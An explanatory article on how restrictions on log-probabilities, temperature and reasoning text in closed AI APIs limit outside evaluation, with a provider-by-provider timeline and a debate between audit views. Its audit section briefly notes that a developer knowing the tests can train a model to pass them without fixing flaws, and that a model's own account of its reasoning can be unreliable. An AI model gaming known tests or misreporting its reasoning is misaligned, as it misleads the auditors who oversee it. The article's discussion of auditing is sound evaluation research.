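# How API restrictions on closed language models limit outside evaluation

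## How language models assign probabilities and what an API can return

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had language models forecast series of numbers by continuing the digits as text. They could score forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-3 by likelihood, the probability the model had given to the values that followed. OpenAI's interface did not allow this for the later GPT-4, so they instead used a score that needs only sampled forecasts.

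GPT-3 and GPT-4 are closed models. OpenAI keeps the weights, the learned numbers that define each model, and outsiders send text through an application programming interface (API) and receive what the company chooses to return. A language model computes probabilities before it produces any text, and many standard tests use those probabilities directly, so outside evaluation depends partly on access to them. An API may return all of them, a few, or none. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, anyone can download the weights and compute every probability themselves.

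### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a few digits. A fixed procedure called the tokeniser splits text into tokens from a set vocabulary. Most tokenisers give frequent strings their own token, and the splits can fall in odd places. For example, Gruver and colleagues point out that GPT-3's tokeniser splits the number 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630.

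At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution, which depends on all the text so far. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, or logprob.

The likelihood of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities. For a text of three tokens:

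p(t₁, t₂, t₃) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

If the three factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the likelihood is their product, 0.06. For long texts, the product becomes unmanageably small, so researchers add the factors' logarithms instead. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, here 0.69 + 0.92 + 1.20 = 2.81. A lower NLL means the model gave the text a higher probability.

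The calculation takes little computation for anyone who has the model's full output. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their testing software, the LM Evaluation Harness, handles a multiple-choice question. It joins the question to one candidate answer, runs the model once over the joined text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. It repeats this for each candidate and takes the one with the highest total as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the total, so raw totals tend to favour short answers, and evaluators often divide by length. The software can request the log-likelihood of a given answer, the perplexity of a given document, or freely generated text, and only the last of these works without probabilities.

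Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token. In the example, the average is 2.81 / 3 = 0.94, so the perplexity is e^0.94, or about 2.55. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a study of language modelling on small computing budgets, describes perplexity as an effective vocabulary size. Here, the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among about two and a half tokens.

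Perplexity can mislead because it is calculated per token. Suppose a second model, with a different tokeniser, cuts the same text into six tokens and also gives it a likelihood of 0.06. Its perplexity is 1.60, which differs from the first model's even though both predicted the text equally well. The distortion can be severe when models are compared across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a model given text in a script absent from its training. The tokeniser breaks the text into very small pieces, down to single bytes, and the larger token count lowers the perplexity although the model has not learned the language.

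Bits per byte removes this problem by dividing by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model. Dividing an NLL of 2.81 by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to 4.06 bits, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.34 bits per byte.

That makes the figures comparable in the sense that equal predictions get equal scores, but the tokeniser still affects them. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so a fully neutral measure would rate them equally. On English web text, however, bits per byte favoured a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The advantage comes from the tokeniser, which has already learned which strings are common. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can score untrained models equally while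 also giving equal predictions equal scores and rating only the true distribution best. Bits per byte therefore shows which pair of model and tokeniser encodes a text in fewer bits, but it is a poor guide to which pair is more useful. Across 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenisers, the strongest correlation between bits per byte and any of four benchmark scores was −0.30.

### Sampling and temperature

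To generate text, software draws a token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The person running the model can reshape the distribution before each draw, usually by setting the temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

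At a temperature (T) of 1, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep those probabilities. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and as T approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. At T = 2 they flatten to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Another common control, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

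Token frequencies in sampled text reflect sampling adjustments such as temperature, but reported log-probabilities may not. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which used GPT-4 to simulate survey respondents, reports that OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for that model calculated before any sampling adjustment, so temperature does not change them. At T = 0.5, such an API could correctly report a probability of 0.5 for a token that appears in 66% of samples, because the reported probability excludes the effect of temperature.

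### What the distribution describes after chat and reasoning training

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model, and its probabilities estimate how often each continuation would occur in text like its training data. Developers then train it further to be an assistant, first on examples of good responses and then usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer.

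Reinforcement learning changes the training objective to maximizing reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the basic reward objective treats the model as a policy for choosing actions. If one response earns the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that response. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution, but the reward still favors concentrating probability on the highest-reward response.

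In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to show that the probability a model gives an answer may not be its confidence in that answer. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the frequency of honest reports should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model asked to predict the next toss, and aiming to be right as often as possible, should answer "heads" every time, with probability 1. It would be a mistake to read that 1 as the model's confidence in heads. They argue that much of what researchers call overconfidence in chat models is a confusion between these two distributions, which should not be expected to match.

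*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that chat training changes the probabilities a model assigns. It compares base versions of Llama 2 and the open model OLMo with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat versions had consistently worse perplexity, even on conversations with assistants, and further training on each body of text did not remove the gap. On their own output, the chat versions gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

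It is less clear how much information this destroys. In a quick experiment, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a chat-trained model was badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities did not match how often it was right. Using a temperature of 2.5 for all the tests largely fixed this. The training therefore seems mostly to have sharpened the model's distribution over fixed answer choices, which was still informative. The paper warned that this result may not hold for models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Checking that requires probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them.

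Reasoning models add another layer. Such a model writes intermediate reasoning z, often hidden from the user, before its answer y to a question x. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have produced, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out:

P(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The log-probability of the final answer gives only the last factor, p(y | x, z), which is the probability of that answer given the prompt and the one line of reasoning that occurred. Suppose a model's reasoning favours answer A in 70% of runs and answer B in the rest, and the model then writes the favoured answer with probability 0.99. Nearly every run would show a probability of 0.99 for the answer given, although the overall probability that the model answers A is about 0.70.

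*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked models that take both images and text to answer questions from a mathematics benchmark, then to reason and answer again with their earlier work still visible. The log-probabilities of the first answers were informative, but after one further round they moved close to zero, meaning a probability near 1. The models could copy their earlier answers, so this design exaggerates the effect, though the paper argues that a single line of reasoning has a weaker effect of the same kind. For a reasoning model, running the whole process many times and counting the answers can therefore be more informative than one reported log-probability.

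### Levels of access

Auditors usually sort access into three classes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and analyse outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including to the weights. It counts sampling probabilities as grey-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also class log-probabilities as grey-box, and note that they can reduce the variance of an evaluation's results. These three classes are too coarse for the measurements discussed here, and five levels work better, because two grey-box APIs can differ in whether they let an auditor compute a likelihood at all.

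The most generous level of access is the full distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Anyone running an open-weight model has this. With it, a researcher can calculate exact entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is, by summing −p log p over the whole vocabulary. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) relies on such a sum in its statistical approach to identifying which model wrote a text. One level down, researchers get probabilities only for tokens they supply. Calculating exact entropy would then take a separate query for nearly every token in the vocabulary at every position, which is impractical.

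Prompt scoring returns the log-probability of each token in a text that the researcher supplies. This is enough to calculate a document's likelihood, perplexity and bits per byte, and to compare two fixed sentences. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give an example in which a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with either "leaves" or "water". The test is whether the model gives the possible word a higher probability than the impossible one, even if neither is its first choice. Without prompt scoring, an outsider cannot count on getting the likelihood of a chosen text, such as the values that GPT-4 was supposed to forecast.

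Some APIs return log-probabilities only for the k most likely tokens (top-k) at each position of the text the model generates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that k was limited to 5, 8 or 20, depending on the provider. If a supplied text contains even one token outside the list, its full likelihood cannot be calculated, because that token's probability is missing. Researchers can sometimes get around this by changing the question. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed scores for specified target tokens, which the closed APIs it tried did not supply. It instead asked two OpenAI models yes-or-no questions and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. The paper calls this a weaker test, and it lost a few cases because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list.

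When an API returns only text, researchers can't see differences between very small probabilities. If "no" has a probability of 0.0001, a hundred samples will most likely all be "yes", and the same would be true if the probability were ten times smaller. Researchers can still estimate larger probabilities by sampling repeatedly, counting how often a token appears in m draws and dividing by m, but this takes many requests where one used to be enough. The estimate describes the model's own distribution only if the draws are made at temperature 1 with no part of the distribution cut off, so this approach depends on sampling controls.

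With only sampled text and no control over the settings, an evaluator cannot make even that estimate. A token that appears in 66% of samples might have a probability of 0.66, or a probability of 0.5 under a temperature of 0.5, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the counts alone. Michaelov and colleagues report that closed interfaces do not generally disclose how they choose tokens. Most chat products also add hidden instructions before the user's text. An evaluator can still grade the answers, count how often the product gives each one, or ask the model to write down how confident it is. Those counts describe the product under its current settings, which is what a study of its effects on users needs, but they do not give the underlying model's probabilities.

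## What the main commercial APIs have returned since 2020

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, a researcher could send GPT-3 a text and get back log-probabilities for its tokens. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 return no log-probabilities and don't let users set the temperature. In between, OpenAI twice withdrew log-probabilities and later restored some of them. Google announced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in 2025 but dropped them from newer models within about a year. Anthropic never offered them.

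*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which closed models return log-probabilities. The table combines that list with the developers' documentation and, for a few entries, users' reports. "Top 20" means the API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position.

| Developer | Date | Model | Prompt scoring | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Temperature | Reasoning text |
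|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2020 | GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Adjustable | No reasoning stage |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | First chat models, including GPT-4 | No | No | Adjustable | No reasoning stage |
| OpenAI | About Dec 2023 | Chat models | No | Yes | Adjustable | No reasoning stage |
| OpenAI | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | No | Top 20 | Adjustable | No reasoning stage |
| OpenAI | Dec 2024, Aug 2025 | o1, GPT-5 | No | No | Fixed | Hidden |
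| OpenAI | Dec 2025, Mar 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | No | Top 5, with reasoning off | Accepted with reasoning off | Hidden |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Fixed | Hidden |
| Google | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | No | Top 20 | Adjustable | Summaries on request |
| Google | Nov 2025, Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | No | At first, then withdrawn | Adjustable, with a warning | Summaries on request |
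| Google | July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | No | Ignored | Summaries on request |
| Anthropic | Before Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | Adjustable | Summaries by default |
| Anthropic | Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No | Default only | Summaries on request |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | Default only | Summaries on request |

### OpenAI

GPT-3's completions interface could return log-probabilities for the prompt as well as for generated text, and Gruver and colleagues used this to score its forecasts by likelihood. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a new chat interface that at first returned no log-probabilities. Around December 2023 the company added them, but only for tokens the model generates. That limit still applied in October 2026, when callers could get log-probabilities for output tokens and for up to 20 of the most likely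 tokens at each position, according to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the chat interface.

The change came too late for the GPT-4 forecasts, and it would not have been enough for them anyway because it did not include prompt scoring. OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4 on 23 October 2026, after which outsiders cannot rerun that part of the study.

This partial access ended with reasoning models. Hsiao lists no log-probabilities for o1 or GPT-5. GPT-4.1, which was released between them but has no reasoning stage, returned the top 20. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of o1 and GPT-5. A third-party reference, *openai chat completions*, lists temperature and nucleus sampling among the settings that both models reject.

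Some access to log-probabilities returned with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Hsiao describes it as dependent on configuration and limited to 5 tokens. The relevant setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Users who set it to "none", which makes the model answer directly, got inconsistent results and compared them in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. One user could get the log-probability of each generated token from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternative tokens failed on all of these except GPT-5.1. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

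These reports do not fit a firm limit of 5. The failed requests also returned generic server errors, whereas for GPT-5 OpenAI's API returns a specific message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Some of the failures may therefore have been faults rather than deliberate limits, and a study that relies on this access would need to record the exact request and the date.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, nucleus sampling and all log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from "low" to "max" and rules out the old completions interface, so developers cannot use that interface to score prompts.

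GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none" as a reasoning effort. The guide implies that they can then return log-probabilities, but it doesn't give a top-k limit. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so its probabilities with reasoning off describe answers that most of its users may never get. The guide only covers models up to GPT-6.1, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 follows the same rules.

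### Google

Before 2025, access to Gemini's log-probabilities was patchy. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reported hitting a daily cap after three calls. Another user, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, reported that for nearly a year the feature had been available only intermittently on both the Gemini API and Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

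Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini in Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The model chose "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.98. "Positive" had a probability of about 0.008 and "Negative" about 0.004. Callers could request between 1 and 20 alternatives. Dong suggested sending an answer to a human reviewer when the top two were close, which the label alone would not show.

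The withdrawal is harder to date. Hsiao places it at Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text and at Gemini 3.0 Pro in the appendix. A user's report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* helps explain the mismatch. The user had been getting log-probabilities from preview versions of both models on Vertex AI, until one day requests to both returned an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, so the errors began then or later. Hsiao's list marks both models as having no log-probabilities, which matches what happened after the change but apparently not what they returned at first.

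In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing feature was a bug or a deliberate change. A staff member replied in August 2026 that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was working as intended, but gave no reason. Researchers have used API probabilities to extract information about closed models, but the staff member did not link the withdrawal to that work.

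API restrictions limited Hsiao's own study, which was designed to compare scores based on log-probabilities with the confidence that models state in words. The study covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the comparison was possible only for four OpenAI models.

J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, a 22 September 2026 entry in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that access to the 2.5 models is restricted to existing users. Google would therefore direct a research group new to the Gemini API to models that don't return log-probabilities.

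According to the same log, the Interactions API, a newer interface, has been Google's default since June 2026. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why it had no log-probability fields. The reply was that this omission was also intentional, and this time it included a reason, which was that Google had simplified the interface to return only a single best answer.

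Google gradually removed control over sampling. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that temperatures below 1.0 could cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated temperature and the two settings that cut off unlikely tokens, top-p (nucleus sampling) and top-k (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). This top-k setting limits which tokens the model can draw and is separate from the number of log-probabilities an API returns.

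Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, and Google says future generations will return an error. The notice predates Gemini 4 but applies to all later Gemini releases, so it should cover Gemini 4. The staff reply about log-probabilities mentioned only 3.X models, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns them.

Developers can request summaries of Gemini's reasoning. AG2 (2025), the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes this option as supported by all the Gemini models it covers. The API also returns "thought signatures", which are encrypted records of the reasoning. Developers can send these back so the model can continue from them, but evaluators can't use them to read the reasoning.

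### Anthropic

Anthropic's API never returned log-probabilities for Claude, according to Hsiao, but evaluators have lost other controls that it once offered. One was prefilling, in which a developer writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator could prefill "The answer is (" so that the next token would almost certainly be a letter, then estimate the probability of each option by sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 1.

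According to Anthropic's guide to migrating to Claude Opus 5, prefilling ended with Claude Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.7 onward, the API also rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Opus 4.7 also changed the tokeniser. In a post titled *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a user refers to the April 2026 migration guide and complains that there was no transition period.

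The fixed temperature stops evaluators from testing how the model behaves at other temperatures, but they know which temperature applies, and 1 is the right setting for estimating probabilities from repeated samples. Anthropic notes that a temperature of 0, which some evaluators use in the hope of getting the same answer each time, never guaranteed identical outputs. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, AWS. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99 and below 1, or unset. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists nearly the same limits. At those settings, sampling removes at most about 1% of the probability at each position.

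The fixed values for OpenAI's reasoning models are less certain. The third-party list that describes them as rejecting the temperature setting gives both temperature and top-p as 1, but a user in the GPT-5.2 thread claims that OpenAI forces top-p to 0.98. If that user is right, sampled text would slightly overrepresent likely tokens and leave out some rare ones.

Settings that an API ignores are more dangerous for research than settings it rejects. If an evaluator runs an old script, written for a temperature of 0, on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model uses its default temperature instead. The replies look normal, so the evaluator may report them as temperature-0 results. Intermediaries can cause the same error. Anthropic's API rejects a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, silently drops the setting, so the request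 succeeds.

Opus 4.6 returned a summary of Claude's reasoning by default. Starting with Opus 4.7, Opus models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Anthropic's Fable models do the same, and the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an additional option that shows progress updates while the reasoning stays hidden.

Unlike Opus 5, Fable 5.2 does not let developers turn its reasoning off. Evaluators can lower the effort level, but they cannot compare its answers with and without reasoning. Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilled replies and requests that force it to call a particular tool, both of which were ways to control the form of an answer. Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead, which make the reply match a format the developer specifies. These can replace prefilling when an evaluator only needs an answer from a fixed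 list, but they do not provide the probability of each option.

Fable 5.2's reasoning comes in blocks that work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If a second research team continues a stored conversation from its own, unlinked account, the API removes those blocks before the model receives the request. The request still succeeds, but the model continues without its earlier reasoning, so the second team has not exactly repeated the first team's test.

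### Hosts of open-weight models

Researchers can also reach open-weight models through commercial APIs, and some hosts still offer the controls that the closed models have lost. EmpirioLabs' *Gemma 4 E4B API*, for example, lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 for a small model whose weights Google has published. It also accepts top-p and a minimum probability for sampled tokens.

The host of an open-weight model decides what its API returns, so a hosted copy may not give full access to probabilities. A researcher who finds the API too limited can run the model themselves, and can keep that exact version after the host changes or removes its own. Researchers can do neither with a closed model such as Gemini, and exact likelihoods from the open-weight Gemma are no substitute for Gemini's.

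## Three views on how much the restrictions matter

Researchers, auditors and developers disagree about how much outsiders lose when a closed model returns no probabilities. Some researchers think that many scientific claims about a model are unreliable without them, and advise colleagues to study open-weight models instead. Some auditors think that outputs are enough, because outputs are what affect people. Developers worry that detailed outputs help competitors copy their models, and several policy researchers suggest giving them only to evaluators developers have vetted.

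### Evaluation needs probabilities

A study of a language model is only useful if its result helps predict how that model will behave later. To make that prediction, the researcher has to know which model produced the result, whether the model itself caused the behaviour, and the value of the variable the claim is about. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models do not fully meet any of these requirements, and conclude that such models are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining language models.

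A closed model can change while its name stays the same. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now check the GPT-3.5 results, because OpenAI has retired both versions. Developers could largely solve this versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and assuring users that these versions have not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all of this.

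The credit-assignment problem arises because a commercial system often contains more than a language model. It may add a hidden prompt, a filter, web search or a calculator. If the system does well at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether the language model did the calculations.

Missing probabilities are part of what they call the information-restriction problem. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know the model's confidence in its first choice, and most methods for estimating this use token probabilities. Linguists use probabilities to test a model's grammar, by comparing the probability of a grammatical sentence with that of a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Asking the model which sentence is grammatical also tests its ability to answer questions about language. Larger and more heavily trained models are better at that, so the substitute may overestimate closed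 models.

Michaelov and colleagues summarise what each kind of model can support:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if the developer solves versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if developers solve versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
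| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if the developer solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, though it may also take training data or code |

The table lists restricted information as an obstacle only to explaining behaviour. The paper's text says that it also limits evaluation and comparison, but that text outputs could support reliable evaluations of limited scope if developers solved the other two problems. Restoring log-probabilities would therefore remove only one of the three obstacles. An API that returned every probability would still be a poor tool for research if the model behind it changed without notice.

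They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and otherwise to explain how they dealt with each problem. They want reviewers to treat doing neither as grounds for rejecting a paper.

This advice is hard to follow when the question is about the most capable models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers, and seven mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One of them studied whether a model could keep track of words after a user replaced them with x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but large open models struggled, so the researcher doubted that the open models' inner workings were worth studying. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, but a study of one still can't establish whether GPT-6 Astra is dangerous.

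Casper, Ezell and colleagues make a related case about audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They give five reasons why testing inputs and outputs is not enough:

- There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss hidden failures.
- Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it.
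- Results depend on the tests chosen, and a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.
- Explanations inferred from outputs are often unreliable, including a model's own account of its reasoning.
- Finding a failure this way gives little help in fixing it.

One example is an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' political views. From outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model does not seem to pander. Access to the model's internals would let the auditor check whether they represent a user as conservative or liberal. If they do not, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that contributed to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argues that good behaviour is more reassuring when evaluators also understand what produces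 it.

Most of this is an argument for access to weights and internal states. Access to sampling probabilities adds only one technique to those the paper lists for black-box audits. Auditors can use the probabilities to guide a search for inputs that make the model fail. An auditor who regained log-probabilities would still face most of the five limits.

### Outputs are what users meet

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that an audit's purpose is to decide whether something is going wrong, so an auditor should examine how a system treats people, since that is how it harms them. If a healthcare algorithm treats black patients badly, the auditor only needs to establish that. The engineers who will repair it should work out which component is at fault, and she thinks an auditor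 who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest. She also doesn't mind if a system's underlying reasoning is flawed, as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

O'Neil also denies that auditors have to guess which inputs matter. Her auditors use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people. Most outsiders lack this access. Companies give her the data, sometimes because regulators require it, but a researcher with an ordinary API account can't see other users' conversations. An unreleased model has no such history. Her approach suits a system that makes the same kind of decision many times, but it is weaker for a general chatbot, whose worst failure may be rare and may not have happened yet.

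The case for testing outputs is simpler for benchmarks that grade finished work. Hsiao notes that coding, mathematics and many agent tasks have answers that evaluators can check for correctness. A program that passes its tests gets the same score whatever probability the model assigned to each token. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models for some work of this kind, such as helping to produce mathematical proofs.

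In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that sampling a model's outputs was enough for many evaluations of capability and safety. One researcher they interviewed said there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit" in testing what models do with a given input. Another warned that statistically significant results could be expensive to get on an academic budget. Several interviewees expected behavioural tests to become less adequate as models grew more capable, so the finding is weaker support for relying on outputs today than it was in 2023.

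Reasoning models add another argument that evaluators can do without the probabilities that APIs withhold. The log-probability of a reasoning model's final answer reflects only one line of reasoning, so it doesn't measure how likely the model was to give that answer overall.

This is a good reason not to rely on that number, but it does not fully explain why OpenAI withheld it. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that gpt-5-chat, a non-reasoning variant, also returned no log-probabilities. The argument also does not apply to prompt scoring, because the researcher supplies the text.

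### Detailed outputs help others copy a model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission. Supporters of restricting outputs argue that distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities independently, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. They conclude that developers should limit what their models return to the public, because more revealing outputs make better training material.

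The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little of the original model's safety training. It also describes models' written reasoning as a prime target for copying and says that companies typically hide the full version. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude on a large scale. The company says it is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

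Google reports that attackers have tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Willison, a software developer, writes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. He took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on that reasoning.

These statements are about answers and reasoning, and none of them mentions log-probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, argues that the threat of distillation gives developers an incentive to hide token probabilities. The policy institute LawAI explains that distillation traditionally often meant training on the larger model's probabilities. These give more information than a sampled token because they include the likelihood of every alternative. Charnock and colleagues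 describe a separate risk, that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Protection against copying is therefore a plausible motive for withholding log-probabilities, but these developers have not stated it.

Proposals for structured access, meaning controlled access through an interface, are meant to limit these risks without shutting out evaluators. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial customers have. Bucknall and Trager proposed research APIs that would return logits and offer a choice of sampling methods, at least to trusted researchers working on relevant projects. Charnock and colleagues include log-probabilities in the second of their three levels of access for evaluators, and think developers could provide that level now.

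*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluations. Developers currently decide how much access outside evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that this access is often black-box only, although government institutes and a few non-profit evaluators have had more in some tests.

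### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. An auditor who wants to find out whether a chatbot treats groups of users differently should test the same product that users get. Michaelov and colleagues agree that research on how AI affects people should generally use deployed systems. A linguist studying how language models handle grammar needs probabilities, but can usually get them from an open-weight model.

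Someone can also want auditors to have more access and the public to have less. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also suggest confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

Vetted access would do less for ordinary science, because other researchers could not easily repeat a result that only an approved evaluator could produce. They would also need the same version of the model, which is why Bucknall and Trager want research APIs to keep old versions available.

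Measures against copying could also make outputs harder to test. Anthropic lists large volumes of narrowly focused, highly repetitive prompts among the signs of a distillation attack. An evaluator who asks the same question thousands of times to estimate a probability would produce somewhat similar traffic. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the methods it describes also have harmless uses, which makes attacks hard to detect.

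### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a model's written answers can replace its output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues say that a probability the model writes down is not guaranteed to match its output distribution. Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now the better signal when recent GPT models grade text. Both could be right, because Michaelov and colleagues want to know the distribution itself, while Hsiao wants scores that agree with human ratings. There is less evidence on comparisons between sentences. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) classifies statements by their token probabilities but does not yet compare this method with asking the model directly.

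Evaluators can use samples in place of some probabilities, but views differ on how many they can replace and how much time and money this takes. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* treats repeated sampling as a fallback that is less efficient than reading a probability from a single run. Charnock and colleagues say that log-probabilities could partly make up for short evaluation periods, because evaluators would need fewer samples. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less. The restriction may only make common behaviours slower and more expensive to evaluate, but it could hide very rare ones altogether.

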